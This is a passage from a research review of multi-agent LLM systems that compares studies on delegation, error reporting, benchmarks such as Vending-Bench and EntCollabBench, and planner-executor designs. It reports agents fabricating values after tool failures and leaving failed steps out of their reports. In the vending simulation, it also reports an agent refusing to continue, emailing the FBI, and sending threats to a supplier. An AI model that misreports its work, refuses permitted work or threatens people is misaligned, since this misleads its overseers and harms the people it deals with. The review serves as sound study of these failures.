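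The gap in accuracy does not prove that missing error reports caused the wrong answers. Delegated systems did worse on recent facts in general, and the questions that led to a 403 error may have been harder in one set-up than in another. GPT-5, for instance, opened more pages for questions about recent facts, which were also the ones it did worst on under delegation. A better test would change only what the sub-agents report, which Stojanovska and colleagues tried as one of their repairs.

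Whether agents report failures honestly depends heavily on what the failure looks like. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately made tools fail in 2,100 runs with single agents that worked on files, databases and a local web server. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents admitted that the data was unavailable, or gave no result, in 78% of runs, and asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 15%. When a tool returned only part of the data and no error, the share of wrong or unsupported answers rose to 38%. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

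When a web page is blocked, the sub-agent gets a clear error, but it still has the titles and snippets from its search and may build an answer from those. If it reports only the answer, the orchestrator receives a plausible value with no sign of trouble, and agents are poor at questioning such values. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials. The agents noticed that something was wrong 91.3% of the time after an explicit error message, but only 58.8% of the time after a well-formed wrong value. The second figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. The trials involved ordinary tools, not sub-agents, but an orchestrator uses a sub-agent as a tool, and an answer of "2015" for *The Night We Met* is the same kind of well-formed wrong value.

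### Rejected answers and repeated requests

An orchestrator can also fail to use a good report from a sub-agent. It may reject the answer in favour of its own memory, as gpt-oss-120b did when it kept 2022 as the release year of *A Gathering of Shadows*, or it may send the same task out again. Stojanovska and colleagues counted both responses and checked whether the sub-agent had been right.

Orchestrators questioned or rejected 2.6% of reports on older facts and 3.2% on recent ones. For correct reports, the rates were only 0.3% and 0.2%, so open disagreement was mostly with incorrect reports. Mistakes like rejecting the year for *A Gathering of Shadows* are too rare to explain much of the lost accuracy.

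Repeated delegation was more common and much less well targeted at wrong answers. Orchestrators sent out 6.6% of tasks again on older facts and 8.6% on recent ones. When the first answer was correct, the rates were nearly the same, at 6.4% and 8.8%, so whether they asked again had almost nothing to do with whether the first answer was wrong. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its tasks on the 2019 growth figures, where its accuracy was 0.97 or higher, so the extra calls mostly added cost. Asking again could still help in principle, but a sub-agent given the same false instruction will probably look up the same song.

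The agents that ran the searches also repeated themselves. In 9% of the 5,577 pairs of consecutive queries about the same item, the second query only reworded the first. For example, gpt-oss-120b searched for "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" and then "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". The share was 7% for single agents and 11% under delegation, mainly because GPT-5's share rose from 8% to 19%. Each sub-agent gets only two searches, so one repeat uses half of them.

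In rare cases, orchestrators also divided the work badly by naming several items in one instruction. One orchestrator asked a single sub-agent for the years of five books, which left it two searches for a job that was meant to have ten. gpt-oss-120b did this most often, in 4.5% of its instructions with optional delegation and 2.7% with forced delegation.

### Attempts to repair the system with prompts

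Stojanovska and colleagues tried two additions to the agents' instructions. The first, which they tested on books with Qwen and GPT-5, was an instruction not to repeat a search in different words. The share of repeated queries fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen but rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5, and neither model searched less often.

The second told sub-agents to report the address of every page they could not open. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether missing error reports caused the wrong growth figures.

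| Model and set-up | Without failure reports | With failure reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss-120b, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 |

GPT-5 improved, but with forced delegation it recovered only 9 of the 54 points it had lost compared with the single agent. The other model got worse by about the same amount. With 30 questions per condition, both changes could be partly or wholly due to chance. If the gain is real, missing error reports explain some of GPT-5's loss, but most of the loss must have another cause. A list of blocked pages helps only if the orchestrator uses it to name a different source in the next instruction.

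Other attempts to fix reports with a prompt had similarly modest results. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. False answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of all runs, and by about half when a tool denied access. They did not fall when data was partial (38% before and 40% after), presumably because an agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a prompt that asked for a check after every tool call also did not eliminate the difference between reported errors and plausible wrong values.

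Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a monitor that read the agent's tool results directly. It combined a stronger model with a program that checked whether the values in an answer appeared in those results or followed from them. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and false ones fell to 10.8%. A similar check might catch the guessed year of 1913 for *The Calamity Club*, unless that number happened to appear in the search results. It would not catch 2015 for *The Night We Met*, because the search results supported that year for the song.

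A rule against adding details would have prevented both mistakes, but it would also block details that help. For the book *Sebring*, the orchestrator correctly added that Kristen Ashley was the author, which helped the sub-agent find the right work. The orchestrator also cannot simply accept every report, because sub-agents make mistakes, for instance when several books share a title. Sending the orchestrator each sub-agent's full trace would restore the missing information but fill the context that delegation is supposed to keep short.

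A simpler option would be to copy the user's question word for word into every instruction. The sub-agent that kept finding a novel called *The Calamity Club* could then have seen that the user never mentioned a film. Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this.

### Different models in the two roles

Because the same model always filled both roles, the experiment cannot show whether a better orchestrator or better sub-agents would help more. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) varied the orchestrator and sub-agent models separately. Its questions require several linked look-ups in a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The system got 27.9% right with a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in both roles. Replacing the orchestrator with the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised this to 39.2%, with the small model still doing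 all the searching. Using the larger model for the sub-agents as well added less than three percentage points.

One of their traces shows why the orchestrator matters. The task was to find the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. DeepSeek-V4-Flash asked a sub-agent for his father, then asked for the father's mother, and got the correct answer, Margaret Montgomerie. Qwen3-1.7B began by asking for Hugh's mother. The sub-agent correctly named Anne Livingstone, so the orchestrator asked for her parents and ended up with Helenor Hay. As with *The Night We Met*, the sub-agent correctly answered the question it received. The error spread further here because the orchestrator based its second instruction on the first report.

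However, Cai and colleagues found that delegation helped overall, beating a single agent by 4.5 to 8.6 points for all six models they tested when the same model filled both roles. Part of this gain may come from having a separate copy of Qwen3-32B write the divided system's final answer from the reports, whereas each single agent wrote its own. The smallest model therefore had its final answers written by a far more capable one. When Qwen3-32B filled every role, the same model wrote the answers in both systems, and delegation still raised the score from 31.4% to 36.9%.

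The material may explain why these results differ from those of Stojanovska and colleagues. The Wikipedia copy dates from 2018, so the orchestrator may already know many of the people and places in the questions. None of its pages are blocked, and its creators had restored documents missing from an earlier version. Two of the main problems on the open web, unfamiliar names and blocked pages, are therefore weak or absent. The questions also consist of linked steps, so a capable orchestrator can contribute more than it can when the task is a list of separate facts.

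### Searches for hundreds of facts

A short context is also unlikely to help much on questions with at most five items. *WideSearch* (2025) sets much larger tasks on the live web. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with its date, tour, country, city and venue, and the correct table has 533 rows. On average, the English tasks require about 940 separate facts each, and the Chinese tasks about 2,000.

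Delegating to sub-agents helped all seven models on this benchmark, raising their F1 scores by 3.0 to 6.8 points. Kimi K2, for example, went from 54.4 to 61.2. The F1 score is calculated over the cells of a table and is high only if most of the returned cells are right and few of the required ones are missing. Missing facts were a bigger problem than wrong ones, so it makes sense that more searching would help. The systems with sub-agents searched far more. Claude Sonnet 4 ran about 28 searches per task with sub-agents and 8 without, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it. Even with sub-agents, no model got more than about 5% of the tables completely right.

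*WideSearch* does not compare facts from before and after the models' cutoffs, so its results don't show whether delegation would still help with a long list of new books. An orchestrator given that task could repeat the same false assumption in hundreds of instructions.

Training may be a better remedy than prompting. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B as both orchestrator and sub-agent. They rewarded all the agents in a run based on the final answer. They also averaged over the agents so that runs with many sub-agents did not dominate training. Without this averaging, orchestrators tended to keep creating sub-agents without improving the result. For comparison, they trained a single agent with the same data and tools.

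On *WideSearch*, the trained single agent scored 28.1 and the trained orchestrator with its sub-agents scored 40.0. Delegation raised the untrained model's score by almost as much, from 20.1 to 31.2. The untrained model's score began to fall when it had ten sub-agents at once, while the trained model kept improving up to ten. Xu and colleagues suspect that conflicting reports overwhelmed the untrained orchestrator. On ordinary questions with one short answer, delegation raised the trained model's score by only two points, from 57.0 to 59.0.

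## Delegated actions in a simulated shop and in office workflows

A sub-agent that searches for the wrong thing gives the orchestrator a wrong answer but changes nothing else. A sub-agent that stocks a shop or edits a company's records can make a change that somebody has to find and undo. But an action sometimes exposes a false instruction that a search would not. For example, an attempt to load goods that have not arrived fails, while a search for a song the user never asked about still finds a song.

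### A vending machine run by two agents

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models by having them run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, keep the machine stocked, set prices and collect the takings. Its score was its net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold goods. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the model could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

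The orchestrator does the work that needs only a computer. It handles email, searches the web, and checks its bank balance and the goods in storage. A sub-agent does the physical work, which means moving goods from storage into the machine, collecting cash, setting prices and counting what the machine holds. The split imitates an AI system that directs a person or a robot. The orchestrator has three tools for delegation:

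- sub_agent_specs returns information about the sub-agent, including its tools.
- run_sub_agent sends the sub-agent an instruction as a string of text and starts it.
- chat_with_sub_agent lets the orchestrator ask what the sub-agent did during its run.

The orchestrator can get more than a single final message with the third tool. But none of the tools lets the sub-agent ask the orchestrator a question before acting, so it could only ask by ending its run with the question.

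Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, $2,218, and often used the chat tool to check the results of a restock. Most other models gave instructions without following up. But following up was not enough on its own, since Claude 3.5 Haiku also communicated a lot with its sub-agent and sold an average of 23 items, compared with Sonnet's 1,560.

### Restocking before the delivery

After placing an order, the orchestrator receives a confirmation email with an expected delivery date, then a second email when the goods are in storage. Most of the failed runs that Backlund and Petersson describe went wrong between these two emails. On the morning of the expected date, the orchestrator acted as if the goods had arrived, although they could come later in the day. It told the sub-agent to restock the machine, and the sub-agent returned an error because there was nothing to load.

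At this point the mistake had done almost no harm. The orchestrator could have waited for the second email or checked the storage again later. In the shortest of its five runs, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Sonnet instead treated the error as a system failure. It also wrongly assumed that the rules would end the business after ten days without sales. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and then found that it was still being charged the $2 fee. It wrote to the FBI to report the fee as a cybercrime. When the simulation prompted it to continue, it refused, saying the business was "dead", although by its own count it still had $476.

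Other models made the same initial mistake but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini tried to find someone who could solve the problem, then later began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and made no working call for about 1,300 messages. Haiku checked the storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It sent the supplier daily threats, one of which demanded $30,926.50 within one second.

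Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after declaring at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, so it asked the sub-agent to try again and made some sales.

In these runs, the error began with the orchestrator's false belief about the state of the shop, which led it to give the sub-agent a mistaken instruction. The sub-agent followed the instruction correctly and reported the problem, but the orchestrator drew the wrong conclusion from the report. A single agent could misjudge the delivery date in the same way and would see much the same error. Vending-Bench has no single-agent version, so it shows how a mistaken instruction can lead to a failed business but not whether delegation makes this more likely. A full context does not explain the failures well, since Sonnet, for example, stopped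 selling an average of 51 days after its context had filled up.

The current version of the benchmark seems to have dropped the sub-agent. In slides published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, describes Vending-Bench 2 as one long-running agent with both general and vending-machine tools. The two versions cannot be used to compare the designs because, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, each run now also covers a full simulated year and includes adversarial suppliers.

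Newer models do much better on it. The slides plot scores on a scale up to $10,000. Among models that made a profit, the trend rises by about $800 a month for Western models and $1,050 a month for Chinese ones. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first in the results Petersson presented in the talk, according to AI Engineer.

### Office work divided by permissions

In the vending machine simulation, the orchestrator directs one sub-agent. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. No agent can do a whole task alone. Eight agents do operational work: two in IT and one each in human resources (HR), customer support, the knowledge base, meetings and messages, software development, and software testing. The other three review requests on financial, legal or procurement grounds.

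Each operational agent has email, a calendar, team chat and file storage, and all but the meetings specialist also have tools for their own department's system. Each agent has its own identity token for each system, and the server rejects calls without a valid one, so an agent can't get into another department's system by making up a call. It has to delegate with a tool such as ask_hr_service_specialist_by_http. The sub-agent works in its own context, may delegate further, and returns a report with the headings DONE, UNDONE and ERROR. The orchestrator role moves between agents. The agent that receives the user's request takes it first, and a sub-agent takes it when it delegates.

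The benchmark, EntCollabBench, has 300 tasks. In 200 workflow tasks, agents change records or send messages. The other 100 are approval tasks, which end in a decision. Sixty of the 300 tasks have several stages, each with its own instruction and starting agent. If one stage fails, all later stages count as failed.

Every workflow task has a reference sequence of actions. Three language models judge by majority vote whether each agent did its part, based on the agent's tool calls and the changes in the databases. The majority agreed with human annotators in 97 of 100 cases. A stage passes only if every agent in the reference sequence passes. In approval tasks, the decision, the rules cited and any missing information flagged must match a reference answer.

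The table gives results for five of the 12 models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | One-stage workflows | Multi-stage workflows, by stage | Multi-stage workflows, whole task | One-stage approvals | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.3 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5 | 70.0 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 69.2 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 52.7 |
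| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 5.0 | 67.5 | 42.3 |

Individual agents did much better than these scores suggest. On one-stage tasks, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro did their part correctly about 88% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is coordination between agents, not tool use. But the scoring rule would make workflow scores lower than individual agents' scores even if every failure were a specialist's own mistake. If a task needs four agents and each succeeds 88% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 60% of the time, which is almost exactly DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on one-stage workflows.

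The knowledge-base specialist's results are better evidence that handoffs matter. It passed 64% of the time when it received the user's request directly, but only 46% of the time when another agent started the task. The tasks were not identical, so delegation may not explain the whole gap. The gap also includes cases where the specialist failed without doing anything because no agent passed it the work.

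Multi-stage workflows tended to fail at the last stage. In tasks with three stages, 77% of runs were correct after the first stage, 61% after the second and 25% after the third. Of the runs that were still correct, about one in five failed at the second stage and three in five at the third. The last stage often combines an email, a calendar entry and a handoff to another specialist. GPT-5.4 did particularly badly at this stage. Its meetings and messages specialist, which often handled it, passed only about a third of the time.

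EntCollabBench has no single-agent version either. Companies separate permissions for reasons other than accuracy, and giving one agent every permission would remove the constraint the benchmark is meant to test.

### Three failed handoffs

Yu and colleagues describe three ways in which delegation went wrong, though they do not count how often each occurred.

Sometimes the agent did not delegate. In the last stage of one task, an agent running on Qwen3.5-122B had to send an email, create a calendar event and ask the knowledge-base specialist to update an article. It sent the email and created the event correctly, but then tried to update the article itself without the necessary tools, and the article did not change.

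Some missing handoffs are less clearly mistakes. Yu and colleagues also count a handoff as missing when an agent didn't ask the meetings and messages specialist to send an email or arrange a meeting. But all the operational agents have email and calendar tools, and a system prompt with instructions to do what they can themselves. The judges are supposed to accept equivalent solutions, but some of these failures may come from the reference sequence rather than the agent.

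In other cases, the agent delegated a task without passing on the information needed to do it. One orchestrator asked a specialist to change the knowledge base but left out the text of the article. When the specialist asked for the text, the orchestrator ended the task instead of sending it. The system prompt's instruction to "provide all required context" when delegating did not prevent this.

Agents can also delegate a task too early, or after it is already done. One agent asked the software tester to change a file on a branch (a separate copy of the project's code) before that branch existed, so the tester failed. The orchestrator then created the branch but never repeated the request, and the file stayed unchanged. In other tasks, the developer created a checklist file and then asked the tester to create it, and the tester failed because the file already existed.

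### Misreading a sound instruction

An agent can also carry out an accurate and complete instruction incorrectly. One task began with an update to INC_051, an existing incident record for a network fault. Other agents then had to link an article to the incident, update an HR case and arrange a meeting.

The agent searched for INC_051 by incident number, but INC_051 was an ID, which the system stores separately from the number. When the search found nothing, the agent concluded that the incident did not exist and created a new one, INC_101. The other agents received instructions based on this mistake, so they did their parts correctly but for the wrong incident.

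This substitution is harder to notice than a failed action, because the new record looks valid and most of the work is complete. The final report did contain a clue, describing INC_101 as "originally requested as INC_051". Yu and colleagues found the same substitution in several models, for both incidents and knowledge-base articles.

It is not always clear whether an instruction was sound. In another task, GPT-5.4 had to create an event on "Alice's primary calendar". It used the identifier alice@techcorp.com, but the calendar's identifier was alice-primary. Yu and colleagues say that the task explicitly required alice-primary, but the instruction they print does not contain that identifier. On that wording, the instruction was incomplete and the agent guessed. Under either reading, the agent was wrong to carry on with the rest of the task and leave the missing event out of its report after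 the system replied that the calendar did not exist.

A wrong tool call can also look like a misread instruction. In one case, an agent had to mark an article as "applied" to an incident, meaning that the article had solved the problem. The agent used the wrong parameter name, and the system defaulted to "suggested". The agent may have understood the instruction. A check that rejects unknown parameters would have caught the error, which a clarifying question would not have prevented.

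### How often agents misunderstand each other

Two taxonomies of failure include misunderstandings between agents, but neither measures how often a sub-agent misreads an orchestrator.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies traces from seven systems, some with an orchestrator and others organised like a software company. It identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Three annotators applied the final categories consistently, and a language model then labelled most of the traces.

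The category closest to a misread instruction is failure to ask for clarification, in which an agent proceeds on a wrong assumption. It made up 11.7% of the failures in an April 2025 version of the study, which used just over 200 traces, and 6.8% in a later version with 1,642 traces. The share evidently depends on which systems and tasks are sampled. Withholding information was rare in both versions, at 1.7% and under 1%. These are shares of all the failures found, so they do not measure how likely a particular instruction is to go wrong.

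One example combines a false instruction with a poor report. A supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username was a phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported that the details were incorrect and asked for the right ones, without mentioning the phone number. The supervisor therefore had no reason to think that the email address was the problem, and further attempts failed.

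In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs in which groups of agents debated a question. A run could have several labels. An agent misinterpreted the question in 10.9% of the runs, and agents worked from different interpretations in 3.1%. Roles, permissions or unequal access to information caused problems in 12.2%. Poor information sharing appeared in only 0.9%, but most of these agents saw the same question and read each other's answers, so they had less to pass on than an orchestrator does.

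Misreadings were among the easier errors to correct in these debates. Errors that the whole group had accepted, such as a wrong framing that survived a correction, were more likely to last until the end. Misreadings may be harder to correct in delegation, because a sub-agent usually works alone, while the other agents in a debate also have the question and can point out a misreading.

### False, incomplete or misread?

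To tell the three faults apart in the vending machine case, suppose the orchestrator's intended instruction to the sub-agent is "add 24 cans of cola from storage to the machine and price them at $2.50 each".

| Fault | What goes wrong | Evidence in the trace | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False instruction | The cola has not arrived. | The storage inventory contradicts the instruction at the time the orchestrator sends it. | State check: look in storage first. |
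| Incomplete instruction | The orchestrator leaves out the price. | The price is in the orchestrator's context but not in the instruction. | Required fields: reject an instruction without a product, quantity and price. |
| Misread instruction | The machine already holds 10 cans, and the sub-agent adds 14 to bring the total to 24. | The instruction is true and complete, but the action does not match it. | Clarifying question: ask whether 24 is the number to add or the total. |

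The rows also give a sensible order for diagnosis. An instruction can have more than one fault, and a sub-agent may act strangely because its instruction is false or has a gap, so both should be ruled out before concluding that the sub-agent misread it.

Each remedy prevents only some of the errors. A required field for the type of work would not have helped GPT-5 with *The Night We Met*, because the model would have entered "song" and nothing would have prompted the sub-agent to ask a question. Checking the storage does not supply a missing price, and a sub-agent that receives every field can still read "add 24" as "fill up to 24".

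The tester's missing branch counts as a false instruction, although it looks like a timing problem. The orchestrator sent a request that relied on a branch that did not exist at the time. Checking for the branch before the handoff would have caught the error, much as a pre-execution check catches a bad tool call.

State checks can use many tokens. According to Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly checked the state before it finished a task. On the one-stage workflows it completed successfully, it used an average of 574,000 input tokens, about three times as many as GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5-35B used even more, 702,000 on its successful runs, but passed only 26% of these tasks. A check can also return a misleading result, as it did with INC_051. An agent that finds no record should try another identifier or report the problem before it creates a new record.

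run_sub_agent accepts any string, so enforcing required fields would need a different tool. Even with required fields, an agent can fill one with something useless. In one EntCollabBench task, a developer agent had to copy database code from a shared file into a new one. It didn't fetch the code and wrote a placeholder comment instead. The new file would have passed a check that it was not empty.

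Clarifying questions depend on the sub-agent noticing that it might be wrong and on the orchestrator being available to answer. An agent that misreads an instruction often doesn't doubt its reading. The sub-agent could instead state the change it is about to make, for example "I will raise the total from 10 cans to 24", and wait for approval. The orchestrator could then spot the mistake before anything changes. This would add a message to every action, so it makes most sense for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

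Another option is a verifier that can see the user's original request. Cemri and colleagues added a similar check to ChatDev, a system in which agents play different roles in a software company. Its existing reviewers mostly looked at the code itself, for instance whether it compiled. Adding a check against the task's overall goals raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points. That experiment used GPT-4o on small programs, where the system can just try again after a failed check. In an office workflow, the verifier would have to run before the system sends an email or changes a record.

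## Separate planners and executors

The agents in the simulated shop and office divided tools, permissions and information as well as planning, so those cases can't show whether separating planning from execution helps on its own. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers kept the model, tools and tasks the same and changed how the system planned and executed.

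They compared three set-ups. In "Flat ReAct", an agent alternates reasoning and tool calls without a written plan. In "Plan+ReAct", the model first writes a plan, and the same kind of agent then works with the plan in its context, but nothing forces it to follow the steps. In "Planning-as-Routing", the model only names one of four planning modes. A router, which is a fixed rule and not a model, then starts the program built for that mode:

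- Predefined: a planner writes the whole list of steps, and an executor receives them one at a time. The list never changes.
- Sequential: the executor does one step and reports back, and a replanner keeps or rewrites the remaining steps.
- Hierarchical: an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals, and further orchestrators split those until each piece is a single action for a worker.
- Search: a planner writes up to four competing plans. Executors try each one from a freshly reset environment, and a model acting as judge picks the best attempt without seeing the benchmark's score.

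The tasks came from ALFWorld (household tasks in text form), SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) and two sets of website tasks, WebArena and Mind2Web.

### When the third step is impossible

In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. One plan is to go to the fridge, open it, take the tomato, heat it in the microwave and throw it away. If the fridge contains no tomato, the third step is an invalid action.

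An executor that must follow the plan exactly tries to take the tomato anyway, and the environment rejects the action. The executor then goes to the microwave with nothing to heat. Every later step that needs the tomato fails too, although those steps were sensible when the planner wrote them.

In a system that replans, the executor reports that the fridge has no tomato, and the replanner replaces the third step with a search of the countertop and keeps the rest of the plan. The replanner can make this change only if the executor reports that the tomato is missing.

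A single agent sees the inside of the fridge itself and can go straight to the countertop, but it may lose its place later. Oota and colleagues print a trace in which a Plan+ReAct agent found the tomato on the countertop, which its plan listed as an alternative location. It then opened, closed and used the microwave repeatedly. By its twentieth action, it had twice given the command to heat the tomato and had still not gone to the garbage can.

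The predefined executor in the experiment is less rigid than the strict one described here. It is prompted to treat each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and to ignore any step that does not fit the task. It also has the user's original task, unlike the sub-agent that searched for a film called *The Calamity Club*.

### Abandoned plans and bad plans

When a task fails, the fault may lie in the plan or in its execution. Suppose the task is to wash a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The executor might skip the washing even though it is in the plan, or the planner might leave it out and the executor follow the plan exactly. Both errors put a dirty mug in the coffee machine, but a better planner would help only with the second.

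Oota and colleagues measured how often Plan+ReAct agents carried out all their planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The agents did so in 12–45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, depending on the model and benchmark, and in 42–68% of runs on WebArena. They kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

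These figures are approximate. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld traces and agreed on only 71, and the automatic check agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The four matched executors have no comparable figures. They count as faithful because their programs hand out the steps in the planned order, so an executor that ignored a hint would still count.

A plan's rated quality also predicted success poorly. A language model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans under Plan+ReAct averaged 2.84, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. Its search plans averaged 2.53, and it completed 91%. Within each set-up, the correlation between a plan's rating and task success was at most 0.18.

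### What raised the success rate

The table shows the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved in each set-up. On ALFWorld, the share rose from 0.48 with Plan+ReAct to 0.92 with the search mode. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 0.36 with Plan+ReAct to 0.44 with the hierarchical mode. Each higher figure comes from using one mode for every task in the benchmark, and that mode was chosen after all four had run.

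| Set-up | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ReAct | 0.440 | 0.384 | 0.455 |
| Plan+ReAct | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.472 |
| Predefined | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.372 |
| Sequential | 0.633 | 0.395 | 0.389 |
| Hierarchical | 0.840 | 0.442 | 0.537 |
| Search | 0.918 | 0.400 | 0.580 |
| Mode chosen by the model | 0.721 | 0.415 | 0.460 |

The predefined mode is the simplest split between a planner and an executor. Compared with Plan+ReAct, it scored about eight points higher on ALFWorld and one point higher on SWE-bench, but ten points lower on WebArena. The ALFWorld gain was only one point with Qwen3.6-35B, while Gemma-4-26B rose from 0.153 to 0.515. Giving a model one step at a time may therefore help if it does very badly at managing a whole task.

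Besides separating planning from execution, search makes about three attempts per task. To control for the extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran Flat ReAct three times and had the same judge choose among the results. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this scored 0.526 on ALFWorld, and a perfect judge would have raised the score only to 0.600, so extra attempts don't explain most of search's lead there. One likely reason for the lead is that competing plans send the executors to look in different places. On SWE-bench, however, three ReAct attempts scored 0.410, slightly above search. Search also needs an environment that the program can reset, which rules it out for many real actions, such as emailing a supplier.

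The hierarchical mode did well without repeated attempts, but it generally used more tokens and model calls than Flat ReAct, Plan+ReAct or the two simpler modes. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for dividing a task into small pieces with more computation than for the split alone.

A model that chose its own mode usually did worse than one using the best fixed mode. To test whether the choices suited the tasks, Oota and colleagues shuffled them among the tasks, keeping the number of times each mode appeared the same. The real choices did not do significantly better than the shuffled ones in any of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. Giving the model eight solved examples helped in most cases, by up to 16 points on ALFWorld but much less elsewhere.

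### Removing the split from a working system

In *AblateCell*, Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the split between planner and executor by removing it. Their system reruns published biology models and removes parts of each model to see which parts matter. A planner breaks the job into steps and writes instructions that include file paths, settings and expected outputs. A code agent then writes the scripts, runs them and fixes errors.

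When one agent did both jobs, task success fell from 88.9% to 65.4%, while cost rose from $6.30 to $9.80 and time from 45 to 52 minutes. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop in success to trouble managing the context and repeated trial and error. Their explanation is consistent with the harm that failed attempts do in a long context, but the planner also selects relevant facts from a knowledge base. Removing the knowledge base alone cut success to 70.2%, so part of the planner's value may come from the information it supplies.

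The test covers only three code repositories, CPA, GEARS and BioLORD, all of which predict how single cells respond to genetic changes or infection. The comparison has no measure of variation between runs. The success rate for each repository is the share of successful reproductions multiplied by the share of successful removals, so a moderate drop at both stages looks larger in the combined figure.

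About half of the full system's failures occurred between plan and execution, when it could not match a component named in a paper to the code. For BioLORD, the code agent tried ten times to remove the "decomposed latent space" and changed no files, because the code had no single part with that name.

### Fixed and revised plans

The tomato example suggests that an agent should revise its plan whenever it learns something new. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and revised plans on 158 difficult WebArena tasks. In the fixed version, a planner wrote one plan from the goal and a screenshot of the first page, and an executor used that plan for up to 30 actions. In the revised version, a single agent rewrote its plan before every action.

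Fixed plans came in four formats: a list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and a prose narrative. Revised plans were always lists. Each table cell gives the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs, then the share of all runs that succeeded. The second figure is calculated from the published rates.

| Model in both roles | Revised list | Fixed list | Fixed narrative |
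|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1% / 2.1% | 5.1% / 2.1% | 5.1% / 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.1% / 2.8% | 2.5% / 2.1% | 3.8% / 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.5% / 3.7% | 5.7% / 3.0% | 7.6% / 5.5% |

When both plans were lists, agents with a revised plan solved at least as many tasks as agents with a fixed one, whichever model they used. Results were usually more repeatable with fixed plans, meaning that a task solved once was more likely to be solved again. With Qwen, runs on solved tasks succeeded 85% of the time with a fixed list and 55% with a revised one. GPT-4.1 mini was an exception. Its results were equally repeatable with fixed and revised lists, but less repeatable with fixed checklists and pseudocode than with revised ones.

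In the traces, agents that kept rewriting their plans often repeated the same steps, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as done before finishing them. A fixed plan at least preserves the original list of tasks.

Eight tasks (5.1% of 158) are too few to be conclusive, and all three models are old. Some of the successes might also have come from additional attempts alone. Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with every success because agents without a plan had failed each of these tasks in 25 attempts, but the planning set-ups together made 195 attempts per task.

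*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter kind of fixed plan on 650 office procedures, with simulated versions of services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. A model writes the entire workflow as a program before it sees any actual data, and the program then runs without further calls to the model. The program can contain branches and loops, so the planner could include an instruction like "if the fridge is empty, check the countertop", but only if it foresees the problem. In the step-by-step version, the model sees the data and each result before it chooses the next action.

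Every model was more accurate working step by step than with a workflow planned in advance. The score averages how well a run matches a reference run and whether it makes the right changes without unwanted ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 10.1% with a planned workflow and 50.8% step by step, a gap of 40.7 points. The gap was 15.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5, both with reasoning switched on. Newer models don't always have a smaller gap, as GLM-5.2's was 42.9 points.

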